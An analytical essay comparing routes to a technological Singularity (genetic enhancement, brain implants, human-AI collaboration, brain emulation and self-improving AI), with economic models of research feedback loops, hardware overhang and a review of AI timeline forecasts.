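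Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. A marker is good enough for choosing between embryos, since an embryo that has it will usually have the useful variant too, but changing only the marker would achieve nothing. Bostrom has suggested a different target, which *SRG 4* calls "spell-checking". Everyone carries many rare mutations, and editors might correct the mildly harmful ones without knowing exactly what each one does. This would work only if most rare variants are harmful or have no effect.

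Editing genes in adults' brains would remove the twenty-year wait. In 2025, doctors treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. To raise an adult's intelligence, they would have to make many changes in billions of neurons, which are harder to reach than liver cells. Many of the relevant genes probably act mainly while the brain is developing, so changing them in adults might have little effect.

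### Diminishing returns

Hanson has objected that people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain in intelligence should be harder to get. Past gains offer some support for this view. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. The total rise was far larger than one round of embryo selection offers, but it did not produce an intelligence explosion. However, much of the rise may reflect greater familiarity with abstract puzzles, so it is uncertain how much more intelligent people became.

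People who think large genetic gains are feasible can reply that nobody has yet tried the most powerful methods and that much genetic variation remains unused. In the simplified example of 10,000 variants, an average person has 10,000 of a possible 20,000 favorable copies. A thousand more would, in theory, add 150 points. *SRG 4* reports Bostrom's view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

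Selective breeding can push a trait far beyond its original range. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the oil content of its kernels, which rose from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent over a hundred generations. But the high-oil plants have small kernels and poor yields. Large gains in human intelligence might have drawbacks too, especially if Yudkowsky is right that the brain's parts tolerate only small changes. Adding up the effects of genetic variants may also stop predicting intelligence accurately beyond the normal range, since geneticists have measured those effects only in people within it.

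Hanson's objection therefore seems strong against drugs, schooling and a single round of selection, and weaker against repeated selection or extensive editing. The methods that might avoid diminishing returns don't yet work in people, and nearly all of them would require waiting for children to grow up.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records signals from neurons, stimulates them, or both. Surgeons can implant one in an adult, so there is no need to wait for a child to grow up. Vinge thought in 1993 that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus.

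Implants have since helped patients with several conditions. Cochlear implants let many deaf people understand speech, and deep brain stimulation reduces the tremors of Parkinson's disease. People with paralysis have moved cursors and robotic arms by thinking about the movement. In 2024, researchers in California described a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neuron disease. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into words with roughly 97 per cent accuracy, at about 32 words a minute compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

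These devices restore abilities that most people already have. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that enhancing a healthy brain is likely to be far harder. The surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and one group of Parkinson's patients with implants did worse than similar patients without them on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory. A person with a severe disability may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy scientist would want a large improvement in return, and she can already get most of what an implant might offer from a computer screen.

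His deeper argument is that a faster connection would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could keep up. The eye can send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. An implant that took over that work would have to replace most of what the brain does, so it would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

The argument is less persuasive about signals leaving the brain. People can take in a picture at a glance but need minutes to describe it, so a device that read out complex ideas directly could save time. It would help most when expressing an idea takes longer than having it, which is seldom the case in research.

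The best evidence of an implant improving thought itself comes from research on memory. A small trial published in 2018 studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers recorded each patient's brain activity while the patient was successfully forming memories, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about a third. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so it is not known whether the technique would help someone with a good memory.

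Vinge saw that adding a fast computer connection to an adult brain would be difficult, because the existing wiring leaves little room for it. He suggested giving animal embryos the connection while their brains were still forming, so that the brain could grow around it. If that worked and someone tried it in people, implants would lose their main advantage over genetic methods, which is that nobody has to wait for the users to grow up.

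### People working with AI assistants

External tools need no surgery and have raised human abilities more than any other method. Writing lets people keep far more information than they could remember, and a spreadsheet lets an accountant test a plan in minutes when it would once have taken weeks. In the 1960s, the engineer Douglas Engelbart and his laboratory built computer tools for handling documents and used them to develop better tools. Such tools take effect as soon as people learn to use them.

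AI assistants are the most powerful tools of this kind, and it is hard to say which route they belong to. A researcher can do more with one than alone, and Vinge would probably have called the pair an amplified human. He wanted software that took guidance from its users as well as giving them answers, and engineers now work with coding agents much like this.

He also proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998. In an online tournament in 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. For a few years, a good team could beat the best programs. Amplification then stopped mattering in chess because the programs kept improving and the people didn't. Eventually a human partner rarely added anything,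 and a person who overruled the program was more likely to make the move worse than better.

Research is much less well defined than chess, and for now it needs both the person and the AI assistant. An experienced researcher might have stopped the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested from dropping their best ideas so early. As long as the researcher supplies the judgment that decides whether a project succeeds, it makes sense to say that the assistant amplifies her intelligence. If the assistant chooses the question, runs the experiments and interprets the results while she approves the budget, the intelligence is mostly artificial.

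The gains from each round also accumulate in the AI. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic researchers' work that Claude led grew from almost nothing to about a quarter, while the researchers themselves presumably became a little more experienced. The gains would remain if the company replaced its staff with equally able people. This counts as progress along the AI route because that route's products are speeding up its own development, with people doing the parts that AI cannot yet do.

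Some uses of AI would still count as amplification because they would make the person herself more capable. A program might teach a student to reason better, and she would keep that ability after she stopped using the program. AI could also help geneticists find the variants that affect intelligence, or help engineers interpret signals from an implant. But a better tutor would still need years with each student, and the gains from a better genetic score would come only after a child grew up, while developers can give every user a better model on the day they release it.

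## How fast each route could feed on itself

An improvement can help people find the next one only once someone is using it, so if a route's improvements take decades to mature, that delay recurs in every round. Chalmers built his argument on the proportionality thesis, which specifies how large each generation's gain will be but not how long a generation lasts. In his more optimistic example, every generation gains 10 per cent, and intelligence rises a hundredfold in forty-nine generations. That would take about 25 years if a new generation arrived every six months, but more than 1,200 years if each generation had to spend 25 years growing up and training.

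Chalmers thought critics of the intelligence explosion would do best to attack the proportionality thesis. In a later reply to the 27 authors who commented on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the thesis into a question about what return a mind gets when it reinvests its improvements in further improvement.

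Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. If that number had been below 1, the reaction would have died away. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to manage, because a small share of them emerged only after a delay. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without those late neutrons, the doubling time would have been a tenth of a second. The example shows that growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on what it yields, though Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium.

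Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", easy discoveries run out so quickly that millions of artificial geniuses accomplish only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up over months or years. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains almost at once, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He favored the explosion. People have made enormous progress without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and he expected much faster growth from a mind that could do the equivalent.

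### One round of improvement on each route

Seed AI is software, so developers can copy it in minutes, change one part, run both versions on the same test and delete the worse one. They can also test a thousand changes at once on a thousand copies, then give every copy the change that worked. People cannot copy a skill from one brain to another, so each new scientist has to start learning in infancy.

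Even so, some improvements to AI take a long time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples that take anywhere from seconds (a better program around a language model) to decades (a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips). The table gives the rough length of one round of improvement on each route.

| Route | What one round involves | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
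| Seed AI, same model | An agent rewrites its own tools and instructions, then tests them | Seconds to days |
| Seed AI, new model | Researchers or agents run experiments, then train and test a successor | Months |
| Seed AI or emulation, faster chips | Engineers design and manufacture a new chip | Years, or decades for a new manufacturing method |
| Emulation, better mind | Researchers alter a copy and check that it is cleverer and still sane | Unknown |
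| Amplification, implants | Engineers build a device and doctors test it on volunteers | Years |
| Amplification, genetic | A child grows up and becomes a scientist | 20 to 30 years |

Genetic amplification could complete only about two rounds by the mid-2080s, even with iterated embryo selection, because the enhanced people could not help improve the method until they grew up.

Emulations would share many of the advantages of software. For example, a laboratory could copy an emulation of a trained neuroscientist overnight, but improving the copies would still mean altering a brain that nobody designed.

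But emulations could make themselves faster without becoming smarter. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers themselves run on computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within four years.

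The argument assumes that chip-making speeds up along with the designers. If a fifth of a project is laboratory work and manufacturing that run at their usual pace, designers who think a hundred times faster finish the project only about five times faster. Large numbers of emulations could still transform the economy. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's equations for an economy with emulated workers give a doubling time of months, even though no worker in the model is smarter than a human.

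### A simple model of the loop

Short rounds do not guarantee acceleration, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. The economist Charles Jones developed a model of innovation that economists now apply to this problem. Let A be AI capability, measured by how much research AIs could do on a fixed set of computers, and let R be the effort that goes into AI research. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

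where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more effort. It equals 1 if twice as much effort produces progress twice as fast, and it is smaller if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast after A has doubled.

Now suppose AIs do all the research. R is then proportional to A, because making AIs twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, that is about 13 per cent less time if β = 0.8 and about 15 per cent more if β = 1.2. The table assumes λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

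| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 42 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

A modest difference in β, which researchers could easily miss in noisy data, determines whether a millionfold improvement takes seven years or a century. With β = 0.8, A would become infinite after about 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects this to happen, but he thinks the models may accurately describe part of the process before some limit takes over.

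Progress could slow down even if AIs took over all the research, as it does with β = 1.2, although I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. The AIs would still meet even the strict definition of a seed AI, because the improvements would continue without human designers. They would need 20 years for the first ten doublings, while a fixed number of human researchers would need about 3,200.

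Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the model describes growth in the quantity of research labor but leaves out AIs becoming cleverer. AIs would presumably work on becoming cleverer whenever that helped more than improving efficiency, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### Benthall's objection

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system does the work itself and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

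Benthall (2015) objected in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that recalcitrance may rise as the system uses up the easy improvements. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by a constant amount each year, and there is no explosion. In Jones's model, this corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

Benthall also gave a reason to expect high recalcitrance. Intelligence depends heavily on prediction, and he listed four ways to predict better: calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions, or get better data. Calculations can't improve beyond perfect accuracy, and hardware limits their speed. He argued that a system can intelligently choose better starting assumptions only by learning from data. It has to get more data or hardware from the outside world, where both may become harder to obtain.

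A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't Fear the Reaper* replied that Benthall had shown only that improvement must stop eventually. If the limit is far above human intelligence, it does little to prevent a dangerous explosion. Another pointed out that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence within the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little evidence that it does. Benthall himself had conceded that his argument was not decisive. Bostrom had also anticipated part of it. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes him as saying that constant recalcitrance would cease to hold near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

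The replies refute the claim that an explosion is impossible, but they do not show that one is likely. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the reasons to doubt it. How plausible those assumptions are depends on the returns to research effort, which economists have begun to estimate.

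### Estimates of returns to research effort

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but past growth gives a rough idea of their ratio. If AI has improved at a steady rate while research effort has grown, the extra effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β then equals the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Because the number of staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, they assume that effort has also tripled each year. This makes λ/β about 1, which is the borderline value and twice the ratio in Benthall's example.

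A ratio of 1 would be enough for steady exponential growth if AIs did all the research. They now do only part of it, so when AI becomes twice as efficient, research effort less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the increase by measuring AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

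The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if they are right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the benefit, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

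The conclusion would change if efficiency rose tenfold a year instead of threefold, as another estimate they cite suggests. That would raise λ/β to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, slightly less than the 9 per cent that the survey implies. But 9 per cent is probably too high even if the staff judged their own productivity correctly, because research also needs computing power. If labor accounts for about a third of research costs, as one estimate for training leading models suggests, a fourfold gain in labor productivity raises total research effort by only about 3 per cent per point. The loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the data are too poor to say by how much.

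The loop also seems to be getting stronger. GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-4 did, while GPT-2 was hardly more useful for research than GPT-1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average since early 2025 may therefore understate the gain from the latest models.

### Computing power for experiments

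AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of computing power. If AIs supply abundant labor but the number of computers stays the same, progress depends on how far good thinking can replace experiments. A clever researcher might learn as much from ten well-chosen tests as a mediocre one learns from a hundred, but perhaps even the cleverest researcher would still need those ten.

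Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing can replace researchers' labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. The more companies respond to such a change by using more computing per employee, the more easily computing can replace labor. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution (σ). Above 1, computing and labor can replace each other fairly easily, while at 0 they work only in fixed proportions, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

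Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from 27 yearly observations. When they treated all research computing alike, σ was 2.58, which makes computing and labor strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of AI models by counting how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

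The results differ because large experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. If chips do twice as much computing per dollar but the largest models need ten times as much computing, a full-scale experiment costs five times as much.

The value of σ largely determines whether better software alone could cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires λ/β to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of the research effort counts, so with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 that share would have to be above 80 per cent. If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as they accumulate. Even a fixed team of human researchers could then start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

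The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing each company used for training. They acknowledge that this assumption is especially damaging to the estimate based on large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed. In the estimate based on all research computing, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

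A better guide might be whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-scale test. AIs that were better than people at drawing conclusions from small tests could ease the bottleneck. Computing power is also still growing. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This wider loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop could not, but it would be slower because companies have to build chip factories, data centers and power plants.

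### Tasks left to people, and the time a round takes

If people still have to do a tenth of the research at their usual pace, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to ten times. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI development. If two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process infinitely efficient cuts the total only by half. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress may come in spurts that end when most of the remaining work is work AI cannot do well.

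AI might also rapidly get better at improving algorithms while improving more slowly at most other work. This could transform software and parts of mathematics while the rest of the economy changed slowly. The acceleration might still spread to other work, for example if the AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

Training time also limits how fast AI could improve itself. Jones's model assumes that every gain helps immediately, but a new AI system cannot do research until its developers have trained it. Ord calls the length of each round of improvement the generation time, and proves that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If rounds last one year, then half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they last one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total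 length grows without limit, so only a finite number fit into any given period.

A true mathematical singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, however large the gain from each round. The gains can be small, as long as they add up without limit. Ord allows that AI might shorten rounds by a substantial factor, but he thinks it very unlikely that the time per round can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but the gains from this are likely to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

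He considers the following course plausible:

1. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and AI improves exponentially at a much higher rate.
4. Progress levels off as AI approaches some limit of its hardware, algorithms or data.

Growth could still be very fast even if rounds had a minimum length. With three-month rounds that each doubled AI capability, capability would rise sixteenfold a year. Ord adds that a tenfold speed-up, which would compress a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous even without further acceleration.

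Ord's results also weaken any forecast based on present measurements. Whether growth heads toward infinity depends on returns at every later level of capability, so the feedback loop could become weaker or stronger than it is today. He treats measured returns as limited evidence and recommends that laboratories also report their generation times. The 15 per cent threshold has the same limitation, because it tests only whether progress could sustain an acceleration now.

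### If the loop is weak

A weak loop still speeds up research. If λ/β is 1, a gain of 9 per cent per index point means that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.56 per cent to research effort. The extra effort raises efficiency further, which adds a smaller amount of effort, and the cycle repeats. If the number of researchers and the supply of computing grow steadily, efficiency will eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without AI's help. With the lower figure of 3 per cent per point, it would grow about 1.2 times as fast. METR found that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is between these two figures, although it measures something slightly different.

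AI could therefore arrive first even if the loop never sustained itself. A speed-up of this size would increase its lead over genetic amplification, where each round takes decades. It would also help AI stay ahead of emulation, which has no working product that could speed up its own development. But AI progress would still slow if the supply of people, chips and money stopped growing.

There might then be no sudden Singularity. AI could become more capable than people over many years, without the break in human history that *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats as part of any singularity hypothesis. This would be close to Yudkowsky's "combustion", and developers and governments would have more time to notice problems in one generation of AI before the next arrived.

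A weak loop can also become a strong one with little warning. Fermi's team started up their reactor by pulling out a control rod a few inches at a time. After each early pull the neutron level rose and then leveled off, much as AI progress would with a weak loop. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to announce beforehand which pull would make the reaction sustain itself, but nobody understands AI research well enough to say which of the remaining human tasks would do the same for AI progress if AI took it over.

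## What the order of arrival implies for the date

A Singularity can start as soon as the fastest route is ready. If a seed AI starts an intelligence explosion in 2040, the date is 2040 even if nobody emulates a human brain until 2150 and enhanced children never make much difference. Anyone who thinks AI is promising should therefore expect an early date, however slow the other routes look. Adding a slow route to the list can make the expected date a little earlier, but not later.

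### An illustration with invented rates

Suppose each route's chance of arriving in a given year, if it has not already arrived, stays constant at 5 per cent for seed AI, 1 per cent for amplification and 0.5 per cent for emulation. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

If the routes don't affect one another, their rates add up to 6.5 per cent a year, and the chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−0.065t). This chance falls to one half when t is 0.693 ÷ 0.065, or about 11 years. Each route's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, so the probability that AI comes first is 5 ÷ 6.5, or about 77 per cent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

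| Assumption | Median wait | Chance of an arrival within ten years | Chance that AI is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes, rates as above | 11 years | 48% | 77% |
| AI's rate halved | 17 years | 33% | 62% |
| Both of the other rates doubled | 9 years | 55% | 62% |
| No AI route | 46 years | 14% | none |

Doubling the rates of both brain emulation and intelligence amplification makes the median date only about two years earlier, while removing the AI route makes it about 35 years later. Even if the AI rate is halved, AI still arrives first more than half the time.

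A constant rate is clearly wrong for genetic amplification, because the children have to grow up first. If amplification cannot arrive in the first twenty years, AI's chance of being first rises to 86 per cent and the median wait becomes 13 years. Without AI, the median wait would be about 60 years.

The routes also affect one another. Researchers who map brains already use AI to trace neurons, so progress in AI raises emulation's rate, and enhanced or emulated scientists would raise AI's. Removing AI would therefore change the other routes' rates as well as taking 5 per cent from the sum. Brain mapping would slow without AI software, but money and researchers might move from AI to the other routes, so the actual wait without AI could be longer or shorter than 46 years.

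Some causes, such as cheap computers or a long war, would speed up or delay several routes together. In the extreme case, all three routes share exactly the same luck, so if AI comes unusually early, the others do too. AI would then always come first, and the median wait would be 14 years, the same as for AI alone. Shared luck makes the order certain in this example, but it doesn't make the date any more precise.

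### Hardware overhang

A later Singularity might also be more sudden. Muehlhauser and Salamon describe a future in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to find. When somebody finds it, there is enough computing power to run a great many copies, and AIs could soon outnumber people. This computing power, already in place when the software arrives, is called a hardware overhang. If the same software had come earlier, the first system might have needed the world's largest computer to itself, and people would have had some years to get used to it.

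Overhangs can grow quickly. A company that could run a thousand copies of a program discovered today could run about 36,000 if the program were discovered three years from now. This assumes that the chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, and that the company keeps its share of it.

Emulation might produce the largest overhangs. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures for the technology. For each future in which emulation succeeded, he calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run on the day the first became possible. When computing power was the last requirement to arrive, the number was at most one, and emulated animals would have given people plenty of warning. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the number was often in the hundreds, and in the most extreme quarter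 of cases it was in the billions. A neuroscience breakthrough might also come decades after outsiders had stopped paying attention. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which require the brain to be much simpler than expected.

Trained AI has its own overhang, because the chips that trained a model are then available to run it. If training on 10 trillion tokens took three months, the same chips could produce 30 trillion tokens in the next three, enough to run about 77,000 copies at fifty tokens a second each. The true number would be lower, since chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training a model.

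On the other hand, AI companies put new chips to work almost as soon as they can get them. Software has stayed closer to hardware than in the future Muehlhauser and Salamon describe, where it lags by decades, and each improvement has reached users while the next was still in development. The remaining danger is a discovery that suddenly makes existing chips far more productive. Delaying software while factories kept making chips would increase that danger.

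### Predictions that have already failed

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI and thought 2005 would be better. He called the target a deadline rather than the most likely date, and his estimate at the time was 2020. He believed that nanotechnology would soon give people weapons capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first.

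By 2001 he was more optimistic. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* quotes his forecast that his team's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". "Transhumanity" here means greater-than-human intelligence. He called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. No such AI had appeared by the end of 2020.

A note added to the plan after the Singularity Institute opened in 2000 helps explain the change. Yudkowsky had expected to need a whole industry and a large open-source project, but he now thought a small private team might be enough because he understood seed AI better. The essay on deference treats the forecast as a sign that he overrated his own insights. Its author admits to picking unflattering examples, and Yudkowsky disowned his early work long ago. Still, he was wrong about more than the timing. In the plan, he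 rejected the idea that AI might come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, which is fairly close to how developers eventually made progress.

He was somewhat more accurate about order. He considered AI the best candidate for starting a Singularity, and it is now well ahead of emulation and amplification. But he also guessed that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, no later than 2010, and nobody has yet built the kind he feared, so predictions about order can also be wrong.

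Many others have predicted dates that have since passed. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do, and Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec based his date on an estimate of how many operations a second the brain performs. Computers that fast existed well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow, because it also needed better software and a great deal of computing for training.

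In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. There is good reason to doubt expertise here, because people forecasting human-level AI have not been able to improve by finding out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do the next day.

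### When emulation might arrive

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would first buy a computer fast enough for emulation at each level of detail. They gave 2019 for a model of firing neurons (level 4 on their scale), 2033 for level 5 and 2044 for level 6. They concluded that if level 5 was detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. The date most often quoted for emulation, 2064, does not come from this roadmap.

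The first of those years was too early. Frontier, the first publicly confirmed supercomputer to reach the 10¹⁸ operations a second that level 4 requires, began running in 2022 and cost about $600 million. AI chips do less precise arithmetic much more cheaply, so the shortfall may be smaller if emulations can use that kind of arithmetic.

The 2064 figure is the median from Sandberg's simulation of 2014. In his model, emulation has to wait for four things:

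1. computers fast enough to run a brain in real time
2. a project rich enough to buy them, with a budget somewhere between a million and a billion dollars
3. a scanner that can capture a whole brain in enough detail
4. enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

Sandberg drew each of these at random from a range he considered plausible. The level of detail, for example, centered on level 5, and serious work on scanning whole brains began at some point in the thirty years after 2014. Emulation arrives only once all its requirements are met. Computing power was the last to be met in 56 per cent of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

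Among the scenarios in which emulation succeeded, it arrived by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three-quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent of them. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. Counting those failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is about 40 per cent, and even this assumes that researchers can eventually work out how to turn a scan into a model. Sandberg advised readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

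The date also depends heavily on how computing prices are expected to fall. An earlier version of the model used different price data and gave a median date of 2059 for emulation. Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that this version assumed the cost of computing would soon reach a floor. When Sandberg removed the floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because the new curve followed the slower long-run trend in prices and missed the faster progress after 2000.

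More recent forecasts are vaguer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, puts a human brain simulation "likely a few decades away". Nobody has yet begun to scan a whole human brain, although twelve of the thirty years that Sandberg allowed for this to start have passed. If he reran the model today with his other guesses unchanged, the median date would probably be later.

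### What forecasters expect of AI

There are more forecasts for AI, but they refer to different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, a policy research organization. (Language models wrote most of the draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) The researchers found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates, and that people with similar training can reach very different conclusions from the same data.

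The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that asks thousands of AI researchers for their estimates. In 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, assuming nothing seriously disrupts scientific work. A year earlier, it was 2060. The 2023 median date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date partly by the time an economy takes to adopt new technology. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is probably due largely to how the questions were framed, and a median that depends this much on wording is weak evidence for any particular year.

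In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding standard: AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

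In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expected much earlier dates: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, one system must pass a short list of tests, such as a conversation test and a mathematics exam. The tests for general AI are harder and include a robotics task, but neither set requires mastery of every profession.

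The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, bases its forecasts largely on the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate holds, agents would go from month-long tasks to year-long ones in about 14 to 16 months. A system that could finish a year-long programming job might still choose poor research questions.

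The table compares the main forecasts.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2026 | One AI passes a short list of tests | None | 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | One AI passes harder tests, including robotics | None | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
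| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | One human brain runs in real time | Emulation succeeds | 2064 |
| Sandberg, no floor on computing cost | One human brain runs in real time | Emulation succeeds | 2115 |

### Whether the order is firmer than the dates

These forecasts are better evidence for the order of arrival than for any date. The medians for AI span almost ninety years, but most of them fall before both dates for emulation in the table. None of them is a forecast for seed AI itself, which would probably arrive before most of these events because self-improvement does not require human-level ability.

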